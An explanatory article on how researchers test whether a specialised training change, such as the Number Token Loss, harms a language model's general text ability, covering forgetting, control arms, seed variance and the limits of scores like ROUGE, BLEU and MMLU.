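# Checking whether a specialised training change harms general text ability: standard-task regression tests for language models

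## What does a no-harm check ask?

A no-harm check is a test of whether a training change made for one purpose lowers a language model's scores on ordinary language tasks. Researchers run one when they have changed a model's training to improve something specific, such as its arithmetic or the safety of its answers, and want to know whether it still reads, summarises and continues text as well as it should. They usually give the same tasks to models trained with and without the change and compare the scores. If the scores match, they tend to claim that the change leaves general ability intact (a no-harm claim).

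### Next-token training and added terms

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training consists of running the model over existing text, measuring how badly it predicted each next token, and adjusting the weights to reduce this error. The measure of error is called the training objective, or loss. The standard loss for text is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over tokens.

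Suppose the text reads "She poured the tea into the cup", and the model assigns "cup" a probability of 0.5 from the preceding words. The loss at that position is −ln 0.5, about 0.69. The loss would be 0.11 if the probability were 0.9, and 2.30 if it were 0.1. A three-token passage with those probabilities has a cross-entropy of (0.69 + 0.11 + 2.30) / 3, about 1.03.

Only the correct token's probability enters this sum. If the correct digit is 4, a model that leans towards 5 and a model that leans towards 9 get the same loss, provided both gave the 4 the same probability. This is the complaint behind the Number Token Loss, which Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add to cross-entropy. Many specialised objectives have the same form:

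total loss = cross-entropy + λ × new term

The weight λ sets how much the new term counts in the total loss, and a poor choice can badly damage the text objective. Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, added a term for the distance between the predicted number and the true one. Predictions early in training can be so far off that this term becomes very large, so they started λ at 0.001 or 0.0001. For example, suppose the cross-entropy is 2 and the new term is 40. With λ = 0.3, the new term adds 12 to the total, far more than the cross-entropy does, but with λ = 0.001 it adds only 0.04.

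An added term does not always harm text prediction. The one in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025), which pushes the model's internal representations apart, improved prediction of ordinary text. Some terms are added only to protect the model's existing abilities. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes one that penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on sentences from Wikipedia and books. Researchers test for harm because they cannot tell from the formula whether a term will cause it.

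### How a specialised change could hurt

One way the new loss term can harm text prediction is through the weights that all tokens share. At each training step the software computes a gradient, which gives the direction of weight changes that alters the loss fastest, and the gradient of a sum of two losses is the sum of their gradients. In a model with only two weights, cross-entropy alone might move them by (1, 0) and the new term alone by (−0.5, 1). If the new term is multiplied by λ, the combined step is (1 − 0.5λ, λ). At λ = 0.3 the first weight still moves 85% as far as under cross-entropy alone. Above λ = 2 it moves backwards, and text prediction gets worse although cross-entropy is still in the loss. The same can happen with a term that is zero on every ordinary word, because the weights it moves are also used to predict those words.

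Yu and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative, meaning that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees (definition as given in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, 2026). *Hierarchical Acoustic-Semantic Modeling* (2026) reports such conflicts in Moshi, a model that handles speech and text with shared weights. The speech and text gradients were aligned in layers 0 to 19 but conflicted in layers 23 to 31.

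Training on narrow text can do damage even when no new term is added to the training objective. Specialised training is mostly fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, which may contain nothing but arithmetic or nothing but law. Abro and Tahir (2026) point out in *Spectral Unforgetting* that the usual fine-tuning objective has no term that requires the model to keep unrelated abilities. They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each, and 13 of the 14 resulting models collapsed on at least one benchmark (a standard test set) outside the training task. Of 126 scores on such benchmarks, though, 30 fell by three points or more and 55 rose by at least as much. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports heavier losses, with an average fall of 33.2 points in general abilities. In its worst nutrition model, the rate of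 acknowledging questions that were not about food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%.

A score can also drop because the model has changed how it writes its answers, since automatic scorers look for an answer in a particular place and form. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) read individual outputs from models trained for reasoning about code. Some outputs answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the required option letter, and others put the answer inside Python code.

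*CRMA* (Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, appeared to fall from 79.68% to 57.3% after it had trained on five subject areas in turn. None of its 1,319 answers used the marker that standard scorers look for, so the scorer had picked up numbers from the middle of the working. A corrected scorer gave 69.5%, so format accounted for roughly 12 of the 22 missing points. The correction makes the authors' own product look better, though they reviewed 220 answers by hand. Whether those 12 points count as harm depends on who is asking, because a change of format is a real loss to a user whose software relies on the old one, even though it isn't a loss of mathematical ability.

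### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities during training on something new catastrophic forgetting. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites work on it from 1989 onwards. The basic explanation is that training on the new ability changes weights that the old one depends on, and if the new examples never use the old ability, nothing in the training corrects the damage.

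A model that appears to have forgotten something often still has the knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They taught a model facts from invented biographies of 100,000 people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then moved on to 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, so that a correct answer had to come from knowledge the model still held. Even when they did this at the end of training on the new people, the model got about 96% right.

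Palit and colleagues found cases where a model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while it trained only on new facts, and then slowly declined. A check made during the collapse would look alarming, even though one made a little later would look fairly reassuring. They note that accuracy at a single point cannot show whether the model has lost a fact or only lost access to it.

The definition of forgetting has also widened. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) includes any systematic drift from the original model that harms its abilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. The experiments in *SelfAug* (2025) give some support for this wider definition, because fine-tuning left stored knowledge almost unchanged but substantially weakened the model's ability to follow instructions.

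### Starting model or control arm?

Forgetting means that a model performs worse after training than it did before. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it as accuracy before training minus accuracy after, averaged over tasks other than the one they trained on. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes this before-and-after testing as a widely adopted protocol. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* uses the same kind of comparison to define the performance lost in making a model safer or more helpful, with the model without that training as the baseline.

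The starting model is the model before the specialised training. Comparing the finished model with it measures how much the whole run harmed general text ability, including the effects of the choice of data, the length of training and the new loss. Someone deciding whether to use the finished model needs this figure, but it can't show whether the new loss is to blame, because the run might have done the same damage without that loss.

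To isolate the effect of one training change, researchers need a control arm. An arm is one version of the training recipe, and the control arm is a model trained in the same way except for the change under test. In an invented example, the starting model scores 60 on a reading test, while the control arm and the arm with a new loss both score 55. Training lowered the score by five points, but the new loss caused no further drop compared with ordinary cross-entropy on the same data. The claim "Our method does not harm reading" is then true of the loss but false of the trained model, and papers often leave it unclear which of the two the claim is about.

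The two figures are linked by simple arithmetic:

changed arm − starting model = (control arm − starting model) + (changed arm − control arm)

The disagreement can therefore also go in the opposite direction. If the control arm rises to 65 while the changed arm stays at 60, a before-and-after test shows no loss, even though the new term has prevented the five-point gain that ordinary training would have produced.

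Sharma and colleagues report a real case with all three models. They trained BERT, an older language model, on arithmetic, once with plain cross-entropy and once with their changed loss, and tested both versions on language tasks. The table shows two of those tasks alongside the invented cases. CoLA tests whether a model can judge grammar, and is scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and is scored as per cent correct.

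| Case | Starting model | Control arm | Changed arm | Effect of whole run | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, harm from the run | 60 | 55 | 55 | −5 | 0 |
| Invented, harm from the new loss | 60 | 65 | 60 | 0 | −5 |
| Sharma and colleagues, CoLA | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.58 | −0.01 | +0.50 |
| Sharma and colleagues, MNLI | 83.85 | 32.73 | 84.07 | +0.22 | +51.34 |

The changed loss appears to improve language ability greatly when compared with the control arm, but it only keeps BERT at the level of the starting model. The changed loss also made two additions, the number term and a penalty on moving weights that matter for language. The penalty probably protected BERT's language ability. The paper's main table of language scores has no arm with the number term alone, so the comparison cannot show whether that term helps or hurts.

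How useful a control arm is depends on how closely it matches the other arm. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned the same model to use software tools with the same loss, varying only the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). One combination scored 1.03 points lower on the new task than another but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. If two arms differed in these settings as well as in their loss, the settings could make the loss appear to cause a nine-point harm, or hide a harm that it did cause.

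Using identical settings does not fully solve the problem either, because an extra loss term changes the size of the gradient, and a learning rate that suits one loss may be too high for the other. Joshi and colleagues recommend tuning each method separately, under a shared rule that counts retained abilities as well as gains on the new task.

### Seeds, and a difference that fails to appear

Training software sets some initial weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines both. With a different seed, the same training procedure produces a slightly different model with slightly different scores. In the BERT experiments in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity*, for example, the 40 fine-tuned models in each group differed only in the random starting values for one made-up word.

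For this reason, researchers repeat each arm with several seeds and report the mean and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far single runs typically lie from their mean. If three control runs score 54, 55 and 56, and three runs with the new loss score 53, 55 and 57, both means are 55 and the SDs are 1 and 2. A gap of a point or two between single runs would mean little, because the seed alone produces gaps of that size.

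The equal means do not show that the new loss does no harm, because variation between runs can hide a real difference. Suppose the new loss lowers the true average score by one point, and single runs in both arms vary with an SD of 2. With three runs per arm, the new loss will still have an equal or higher mean score about 27% of the time, if the scores are normally distributed.

Researchers running a no-harm check have less incentive to measure carefully, because they hope to find no effect, and fewer runs or a cruder score make that result easier to get. In most experiments, researchers hope to find an effect, and a small, noisy study makes one harder to detect. Evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated size could support a no-harm claim, and a non-inferiority test checks for this.

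## How is such a check carried out? The Number Token Loss as an example

Zausinger and colleagues presented the Number Token Loss at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025 as a way to make language models better with numbers. Their check for harm to ordinary text is small enough to follow from the formula to the published scores. They trained a model on a reading task three times with the new loss and three times without it. The scores with and without the loss were the same to two decimals, and they concluded that it does not hamper text learning.

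### What the loss adds

Suppose models A and B both give the correct digit, 4, a probability of 0.6, but A puts the remaining 0.4 on 5 and B puts it on 9. Their cross-entropy is the same, 0.51, even though 9 is further from 4 than 5 is. Training also pushes down A's 5 and B's 9 equally strongly, because cross-entropy pushes each wrong token down in proportion to its current probability. Ignoring the distance makes sense for words, which have no numerical order, but it wastes information when the tokens are digits.

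The Number Token Loss adds a penalty that grows with the distance from the correct digit. Its main version uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work means the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. Here the target distribution has all its probability on the correct digit, so there is only one way to reach it, which is to move everything there. The distance then reduces to a simple sum:

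number term = Σ p(j) × |j − y|

In this formula, y is the correct digit, j runs over the digits 0 to 9, and p(j) is the probability the model gives to j. For model A the number term is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and for model B it is 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. The default weight λ is 0.3, so A's total loss is 0.51 + 0.12 = 0.63 and B's is 0.51 + 0.60 = 1.11. When the correct token is a word, the number term is zero.

Zausinger and colleagues also tried a version that squares the difference between the correct digit and the probability-weighted average of the predicted digits. If the correct digit is 4 and a model splits its probability evenly between 0 and 8, the average is exactly 4 and the penalty is zero, even though the model gives the correct digit no probability. The Wasserstein version gives a penalty of 4.0 in this case. Zausinger and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein version and ran the text check only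 on that one.

On a large set of generated mathematics questions, the Wasserstein version raised the accuracy of a model with 220 million weights from 64% to 75% on familiar question types and from 37% to 43% on harder ones. A model with three billion weights improved from 13.5% to 17.7% on GSM8K.

### A reading test turned into a writing test

The text check used MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset from *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018). Its questions are based on short paragraphs of news, fiction, school science and other material, and answering one takes information from more than one sentence. Each question comes with a list of possible answers, any number of which may be correct, and a model normally has to mark each as true or false.

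Zausinger and colleagues changed the task so that the model had to write the answers. The input was the passage followed by the question, and the target output was all the correct answers, with a separator between them. This suits a test of text generation, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from MultiRC in which the passage is about a girl's birthday party and the question is whether her sick friend recovered. Three of the listed answers are correct: "Yes", "Yes, she recovered" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". A model that wrote only "Yes" would have answered the question, but its output would lack most of the words in the target. The scores therefore depend partly on how well a model guesses which rewordings the question writers supplied.

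The check uses three scores. Token accuracy is the share of positions where the model's most probable token is the correct one. BLEU and ROUGE-1 count words or word sequences that an output shares with the target. When Wang and colleagues built the SuperGLUE benchmark, they included MultiRC in its true-or-false form and ruled out some text-generation tasks because of known problems with ROUGE and BLEU.

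The paper's section on the text check does not name the model, but the general description of the experiments indicates that it was T5-Small, which the paper used for all but a few listed experiments. T5-Small takes one text as input and produces another. It has 60 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Training started from its published weights, so this was fine-tuning. Each run had 2.5 million steps with 32 examples per step.

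They scored the models on the validation set, a part of the data kept out of training, but didn't give its size. Their code takes the data from SuperGLUE, whose MultiRC validation set has 953 questions. *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) reports that those questions come from only 83 documents. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together, so these 953 give less information than 953 unrelated questions would.

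The weight of the new term is easy to get wrong because the main text of the paper by Zausinger and colleagues gives 0.3 as the default for all experiments, but the appendix gives 2.0 for this one, as does the training command in their repository. That is nearly seven times the weight they recommend to users of ntloss, their software package for the loss. With λ at 2.0, model B's total loss in the example above would be 4.51 instead of 1.11. The heavier weight makes the check stricter, because a term that does no damage at 2.0 is unlikely to do much at 0.3.

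### What two decimals can hide

The published result is six means, each with a standard deviation over three runs. The last two columns of the table show the largest difference that rounding could hide.

| Score | Cross-entropy alone | With the Number Token Loss | Largest hidden difference | As a share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | 0.36 ± 0.00 | 0.36 ± 0.00 | just under 0.01 | 2.8% |
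| BLEU | 0.13 ± 0.00 | 0.13 ± 0.00 | just under 0.01 | 7.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.32 ± 0.00 | 0.32 ± 0.00 | just under 0.01 | 3.1% |

Any mean from 0.355 up to 0.365 prints as 0.36, and any SD below 0.005 prints as 0.00. Suppose the three control runs had token accuracies of 0.361, 0.365 and 0.368, and the three runs with the new loss had 0.352, 0.355 and 0.359. These invented numbers fit the published table. The means are 0.3647 and 0.3553, and both SDs are about 0.0035, so both groups print as 0.36 ± 0.00. But every control run scored higher than every run with the new loss. A reader who takes "± 0.00" to mean that the runs were identical would miss a consistent drop in accuracy of almost 0.01.

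A gap that large is unlikely, though, because all three scores match. Two means that are 0.005 apart round to the same figure about half the time. If the gap were 0.005 on all three scores, all three pairs would match about one time in eight, treating the scores as independent. With gaps of 0.008, they would match less than one time in a hundred. The true differences are therefore probably well below 0.01. BLEU could still have dropped by 2% or 3%, and a third decimal, which the paper does report for the harder mathematics questions, would be better evidence than this argument.

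Despite the rounding, the check is precise enough to rule out a collapse on this task like the ones that fine-tuning sometimes causes. Any loss of token accuracy hidden by the rounding is less than a tenth of the 0.11 gained on familiar mathematics questions. Someone who wants better arithmetic from a small model might accept a loss that small, but a developer training a large general-purpose model might not, since a loss of even 1% across all text could outweigh a gain on numbers.

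### How often the new term acts

In the MultiRC runs, the new loss term acted only on number tokens in the answers, which made up 1.5% of all answer tokens. The authors believe this is roughly the share in real text. If so, the check is fair in one respect, because it tests the loss under conditions a developer would meet when adding it to general training.

The low share of number tokens also limits what the scores can show. Khashabi and colleagues found an average of 2.58 correct answers per question and 4.7 tokens per answer, which gives roughly 12 answer tokens per question and 11,600 in the validation set. About 170 would be number tokens. (The real counts will be somewhat higher, since T5 splits many words into pieces.) If the new loss raised or lowered accuracy on number tokens by ten percentage points, overall token accuracy would change by only 0.0015. The unchanged scores are therefore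 evidence about the words in the answers but provide little about the numbers.

How strongly the term acted on the weights depends on which tokens it was averaged over. The formula in the paper divides the sum of the number terms by N, the count of all tokens in the text. With 1.5% number tokens, this would shrink the term to about a seventieth of its average size at those tokens. The pseudo-code in the appendix and the ntloss code average over number tokens only. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025), a later paper by other researchers that used the loss for comparison, also divides by the count of number tokens.

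The number term adds much more to the loss when it is averaged over number tokens only than when it is averaged over all tokens. Suppose a model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. If the correct digit is 4, the distances from it add up to 25, so the number term is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. If all digits in a batch are like this, averaging over number tokens only adds 2.0 × 2.5 = 5.0 to the loss, more than twice the cross-entropy of such a digit. Averaging over all tokens adds only 0.075 for the same batch.

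Averaging over number tokens also gives each digit far more weight than a word. A batch of 32 questions has about 390 answer tokens, about six of them number tokens. Cross-entropy weights each answer token by 1/390, while the new term weights each number token by 2.0/6. One unit of distance error on a digit thus counts about 130 times as much as one unit of cross-entropy on a word. Because the term acted strongly on the few tokens it affected, the check is considerably more demanding than the figure of 1.5% suggests.

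The term may have been weaker in the experiments than these calculations assume. The pseudo-code also divides by the number of tokens in the inner sum, a step that appears in neither the formula nor ntloss. If the code for the experiments did the same, the term was at least ten times weaker.

The length of training may also have reduced the effect. The SuperGLUE version of MultiRC has 5,100 training questions, and 2.5 million steps of 32 examples would go through them about 15,700 times. A model will probably memorise the training answers long before that. Once it gives the correct digit a probability near 1, the number term is near zero and barely affects training. The paper does not say whether the models were scored at the end of training or at an earlier point when they performed better. If the scores come from the final models, the new term may have been nearly inactive for most of the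 run.

### A second difference between the arms

The two arms probably differed in their tokenizer as well as their loss. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and T5's standard one has some tokens that stand for several digits at once. The modified version used with the Number Token Loss makes every digit a separate token. The paper's repository has one configuration for T5 with the new loss, another for plain T5, and a third for plain T5 with the modified tokenizer. The command for the control arm on MultiRC uses the second configuration, which keeps the standard tokenizer.

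The arithmetic results support this reading. The same plain configuration produced the cross-entropy baseline in a smaller experiment on integer arithmetic. Its accuracy was 0.34, which matches the figure for cross-entropy with the standard tokenizer in the tokenizer comparison. Changing the tokenizer without adding the new loss raised accuracy to 0.45, and adding the new loss as well lowered it to 0.43. The tokenizer change therefore explains the whole gain over the baseline. The new loss helped only with the standard tokenizer, where it raised accuracy from 0.34 to 0.39. On the harder questions, the changed tokenizer accounts for most of the gain, with a rise from 0.05 to 0.09, and the new loss adds 0.01.

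The consequences for the text check are probably small, because the tokenizers differ only in how they split numbers. A year such as 1987 counts as four tokens in one arm and possibly fewer in the other, so the two token accuracies are not computed over exactly the same tokens. The answers contain so few numbers that this can hardly shift the score by more than about 0.01, but rounding hides differences of about the same size. A small harm from the loss could also cancel out a small benefit from the tokenizer. A third arm with cross-entropy and the changed tokenizer would have separated the two effects, and the paper includes such an arm for arithmetic and for a dataset of jokes rated for humour.

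### From one dataset to pretraining

In their introduction, Zausinger and colleagues list the advantages of the loss, including its low computational overhead and the result of the text check, and conclude that "nothing speaks against using it during LLM pretraining". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns language from a very large and varied body of text. The MultiRC experiment was much narrower than pretraining. It shows that a small model that had already learned English could learn to write answers to one kind of question about equally well with the new term in its loss.

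Even for fine-tuning, this result is narrow. Both arms were trained on MultiRC and tested on other MultiRC questions, so the check measures whether the new loss interferes with learning a text task. It cannot show whether the models kept earlier abilities, such as summarising or translating, because it included neither the starting model nor any other text task.

The benefit and the absence of harm were also shown in different models. The models that improved at arithmetic were trained on mathematics questions with numerical answers, where the new term is active almost all the time, and were not tested on ordinary text. The models in the text check were trained on answers with few numbers and were not tested on arithmetic. A user who wants a model that is good at both would need evidence from a single model. One way to get it would be to train on a mixture of text and mathematics, then run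 both kinds of test on each arm.

Harm would be less likely in pretraining than in the MultiRC runs for two reasons. Each step uses far more text, so the average over number tokens rests on many digits instead of about six, and a few badly predicted digits cannot dominate the update. The recommended λ is also much lower. Other features of pretraining could make harm more likely. The model starts with random weights, so it makes large errors on digits while it is still learning the basics of language. Pretraining text can also include code and tables, where digits make up much more than 1.5% of the text. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these factors matters more. A direct test would train two small models from scratch on the same ordinary text, one with each loss, and compare their cross-entropy on unseen text to three or four decimals.

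Researchers have since used the loss on larger models. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a test of how well models predict the economic behaviour of households, reports that fine-tuning models of 4 and 27 billion weights with the added loss lowered their errors on numerical predictions by 2% to 6%. This is further evidence that the loss helps with numbers, but it doesn't show how the loss affects ordinary text.

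The loss itself has also changed since the check. In the paper's version, the number term can be zero even when the model is badly wrong. Suppose the correct token is 4, and the model gives the word "many" a probability of 0.9 and the 4 a probability of 0.1. No probability lies on a wrong digit, so the number term is zero and only cross-entropy corrects the mistake. ntloss now includes a correction that penalises probability on words wherever a digit is correct. According to its documentation, the experiments in the paper did not use this correction. In this example the corrected term is about 8.2, which adds about 2.5 to the loss at the recommended λ of 0.3.

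When the correction is off, ntloss compares digits only with one another, so the Number Token Loss can affect the prediction of words only through the weights that words and digits share. When it is on, the loss directly moves probability from words to digits at every position where the correct token is a digit. A model might then learn to predict digits slightly too often in similar places where a word belongs. Cross-entropy would counteract this, and the effect may never become large enough to matter. But the correction is on by default, so anyone who keeps the package's settings is training with a loss that the MultiRC check did not test.

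## Which tasks and scores are used, and what can each detect?

The check for whether the Number Token Loss harms general text ability uses three scores from one reading task. Other such checks use reading questions with short fixed answers, the model's loss on ordinary text, summaries, or multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Each has its own scoring rule and cannot detect harm that doesn't affect what that rule counts.

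### Reading comprehension

SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. In its original version, every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. Researchers usually report two scores. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to a reference answer, after a script has removed capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision (the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output):

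F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "Henry II of England". The output "Henry II" is right, but it isn't an exact match, and its F1 is 0.67 because it contains only half of the reference's words. "Henry III of England" is the wrong king but has an F1 of 0.75. Exact match and F1 would both fall sharply if a model could no longer find the relevant phrase. They would also fall if the model still found the phrase but started answering in full sentences, because almost none of its answers would then match exactly and the extra words would lower F1.

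DROP includes questions that require counting, adding or comparing things in a passage. Its F1 is zero whenever the number in the answer is wrong, even if other words match. This makes DROP scores hard to interpret when checking a training loss designed to improve arithmetic. If half the questions depend mainly on arithmetic, a four-point gain on those would cancel a four-point decline on the rest, and the overall score would not show that reading had got worse.

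RACE uses questions from English exams for Chinese school students, with four options each. The score is the percentage of correct choices, so it can reveal a loss of understanding but does not measure writing. MultiRC in its usual true-or-false form has one score that counts a question as correct only if the model marks every option correctly. If a question has five options and the model marks each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the expected score is 59%. If the 90% falls to 88%, the expected score falls to 53%, so a two-point loss per option becomes a six-point loss in the score.

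BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and about 62% of the answers are yes. A model that always answers "yes" scores about 62%, and one that always answers "no" scores about 38%, so a change in which answer a model favours can move the score by 24 points even if the model reads no better or worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped BoolQ from its tests because models usually swung between giving the more common answer and the less common one.

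They also gave twelve base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, several reading tests in two forms, one with written answers and one with multiple-choice options. On DROP, Qwen3 8B scored 57.2 with written answers, 14 points behind Olmo 3 7B, but 78.3 with options, 11 points ahead. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, Qwen2.5 7B scored 40.5 with written answers and 93.5 with options. Options make a question easier, but a 53-point gap suggests that the written score largely measured something other than understanding of the passage. If a specialised change lowers a written reading score, running the same questions with options takes little extra work and can help show whether understanding has declined.

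### Token accuracy and perplexity

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy. The earlier three-token example has a cross-entropy of 1.03, so its perplexity is about 2.8. This means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about 2.8 equally likely tokens.

Token accuracy is coarser than cross-entropy because it depends only on which token has the highest probability. If the probability of the correct token falls from 0.5 to 0.35 but it remains the most likely token, token accuracy stays the same while cross-entropy at that position rises from 0.69 to 1.05. A small, general loss of confidence will therefore usually appear in cross-entropy first.

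Both scores are averages over all tokens, which dilutes any harm to a rare kind of text, such as the numbers in the MultiRC answers. The Olmo 3 developers added masked perplexity, which counts only difficult-to-learn tokens from conversations with chatbots.

Scores per token also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose the answer "1987" has a total loss of 3.0. The loss per token is 3.0 if the year is one token and 0.75 if each digit is a separate token. Dividing by the number of bytes (four, one for each digit) gives 0.75 in both cases. The Olmo 3 developers score small models this way, in bits per byte, on the correct answers to their benchmark questions. Bits per byte would have suited the MultiRC check, whose two arms probably had different tokenizers.

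The more serious limitation is that, when token accuracy and perplexity are computed, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if its earlier predictions were wrong. A model writing on its own has to continue from its mistakes. If it picks an acceptable token 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of writing 100 tokens without an error. At 98%, the chance falls to 13%. A one-point fall in token accuracy could therefore harm long outputs a lot or hardly at all, since many tokens scored as wrong are harmless synonyms. These scores also won't reveal that a model gets stuck repeating a phrase, because it never has to continue from its own output.

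Token accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the result, as an experiment outside ordinary text shows. In *Benchmarking Protein Structure Tokenizers as Generation Targets for Language Models*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write the shapes of proteins as strings of special tokens. With one variant of the training objective, the model got 95.1% of the tokens wrong, against 93.9% with the standard objective, but the resulting shapes were about equally accurate. Their accuracy depended much more on how far the wrong tokens were from the right ones than on how many were wrong. Token accuracy has the same limitation with words, since writing "large" for "big" lowers it as much as writing "guilty" for "innocent".

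### ROUGE and BLEU

Summaries and other free text have no single correct answer, so researchers often compare the output with a reference that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 usually means the F1 for single words, computed much as in SQuAD, and ROUGE-2 is the same score for pairs of adjacent words. BLEU is based on precision. It calculates the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, takes their geometric mean, and lowers the result if the output is too short.

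Suppose the reference is "The court rejected the appeal on Monday".

| Output | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges dismissed a challenge at the start of the week | Yes | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| The court accepted the appeal on Monday | No | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The paraphrase shares only two occurrences of "the" with the reference, while the false summary differs from the reference by one word. In *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018), counting synonyms as matches raised one example summary's score from 0.727 to 0.909 on a variant of ROUGE that compares only nouns and adjectives.

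The choice of dataset affects which harms are likely to show. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with short highlights that often resemble the article's opening, so a model that had lost the ability to condense could still do well by copying the first few sentences. XSum pairs each BBC article with a one-sentence summary in new wording, which makes copying less useful. SAMSum pairs invented chat conversations with summaries, and the main difficulty is tracking who is doing what. ROUGE-1 measures this poorly, because "Tom will pick up Anna" gets a perfect score when the reference is "Anna will pick up Tom".

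ROUGE would detect gross damage such as empty outputs, endless repetition or a switch to another language, but small factual errors hardly affect it. One wrong name in a 50-word summary lowers that summary's score by about 0.02. If a new training loss caused one such error in an extra five summaries out of every hundred, the average score would fall by 0.001, which is too little to notice.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that ROUGE often misses factual errors. It also reports that every paper introducing a new summarisation model at the main computational-linguistics conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is in practice.

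Scores also depend on the software that computes them. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for text that cites scientific papers, replaced one ROUGE package with another during development, and scores rose by about three points. This was mainly because one package reduced words to their stems by default, so that "rejects" would match "rejected". BLEU has the same problem. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) cites a 2018 finding by Post that BLEU scores from different papers are not comparable. In a no-harm check, most of the offset cancels if the same software scores both arms, but it matters a great deal if the control is a score copied from another paper.

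### Multiple-choice tests

MMLU has 14,042 four-option questions from 57 school, university and professional subjects. The score is the percentage correct, but software can work out the model's choice in several ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, describes two that use probabilities. It gives the example of a question about what the Earth's core is mainly made of, with basalt, iron, magma and quartz as options.

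In the cloze format, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The software computes the probability of each answer as a continuation and picks the highest. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so researchers often adjust for length. Suppose the log-probability of the correct answer, "iron", is −3 and that of a wrong answer, "a mixture of liquid rock", is −8. Without an adjustment, the software picks "iron". Dividing by the number of characters, including the space before each answer, gives −0.60 and −0.32, so it picks the wrong answer. Another adjustment divides by the probability that the model gives to the same answer without the question, which helps with unusual words. The choice of adjustment matters less in practice than this example suggests. The ones that Gu and colleagues recommend for each test came within about one point of the best one, averaged over 15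 models.

In the letter format, the prompt labels the options A to D, and the software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters. This tests both knowledge and the ability to match an answer to its label. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models were near chance with letters but clearly above it in the cloze format. Strong models did better with letters. Llama3-70B, for example, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues also tracked a model with seven billion weights through its training and found that it began to handle the letter format on MMLU only after about 400 billion tokens.

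A specialised change could damage a model's skill at matching answers to letters but leave its knowledge intact, or the reverse. Gu and colleagues recommend running both the letter and cloze formats and reporting the better score, which is sensible for comparing weak models with strong ones. In a no-harm check, however, this rule can hide most of a loss. Suppose the control arm scores 55 with letters and 50 with cloze, and the changed arm scores 30 and 50. The reported scores would be 55 and 50, so a 25-point drop in the letter format would appear as a five-point drop. Reporting both formats for both arms is safer.

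They also limit most large tests to a sample of 1,000 questions, arguing that differences in prompt wording usually matter more than the precision gained from extra questions. That argument is weaker for a no-harm check, because the models being compared get the same prompts. The Olmo 3 developers built a 43-task successor, OlmoBaseEval, and returned to full test sets where they could.

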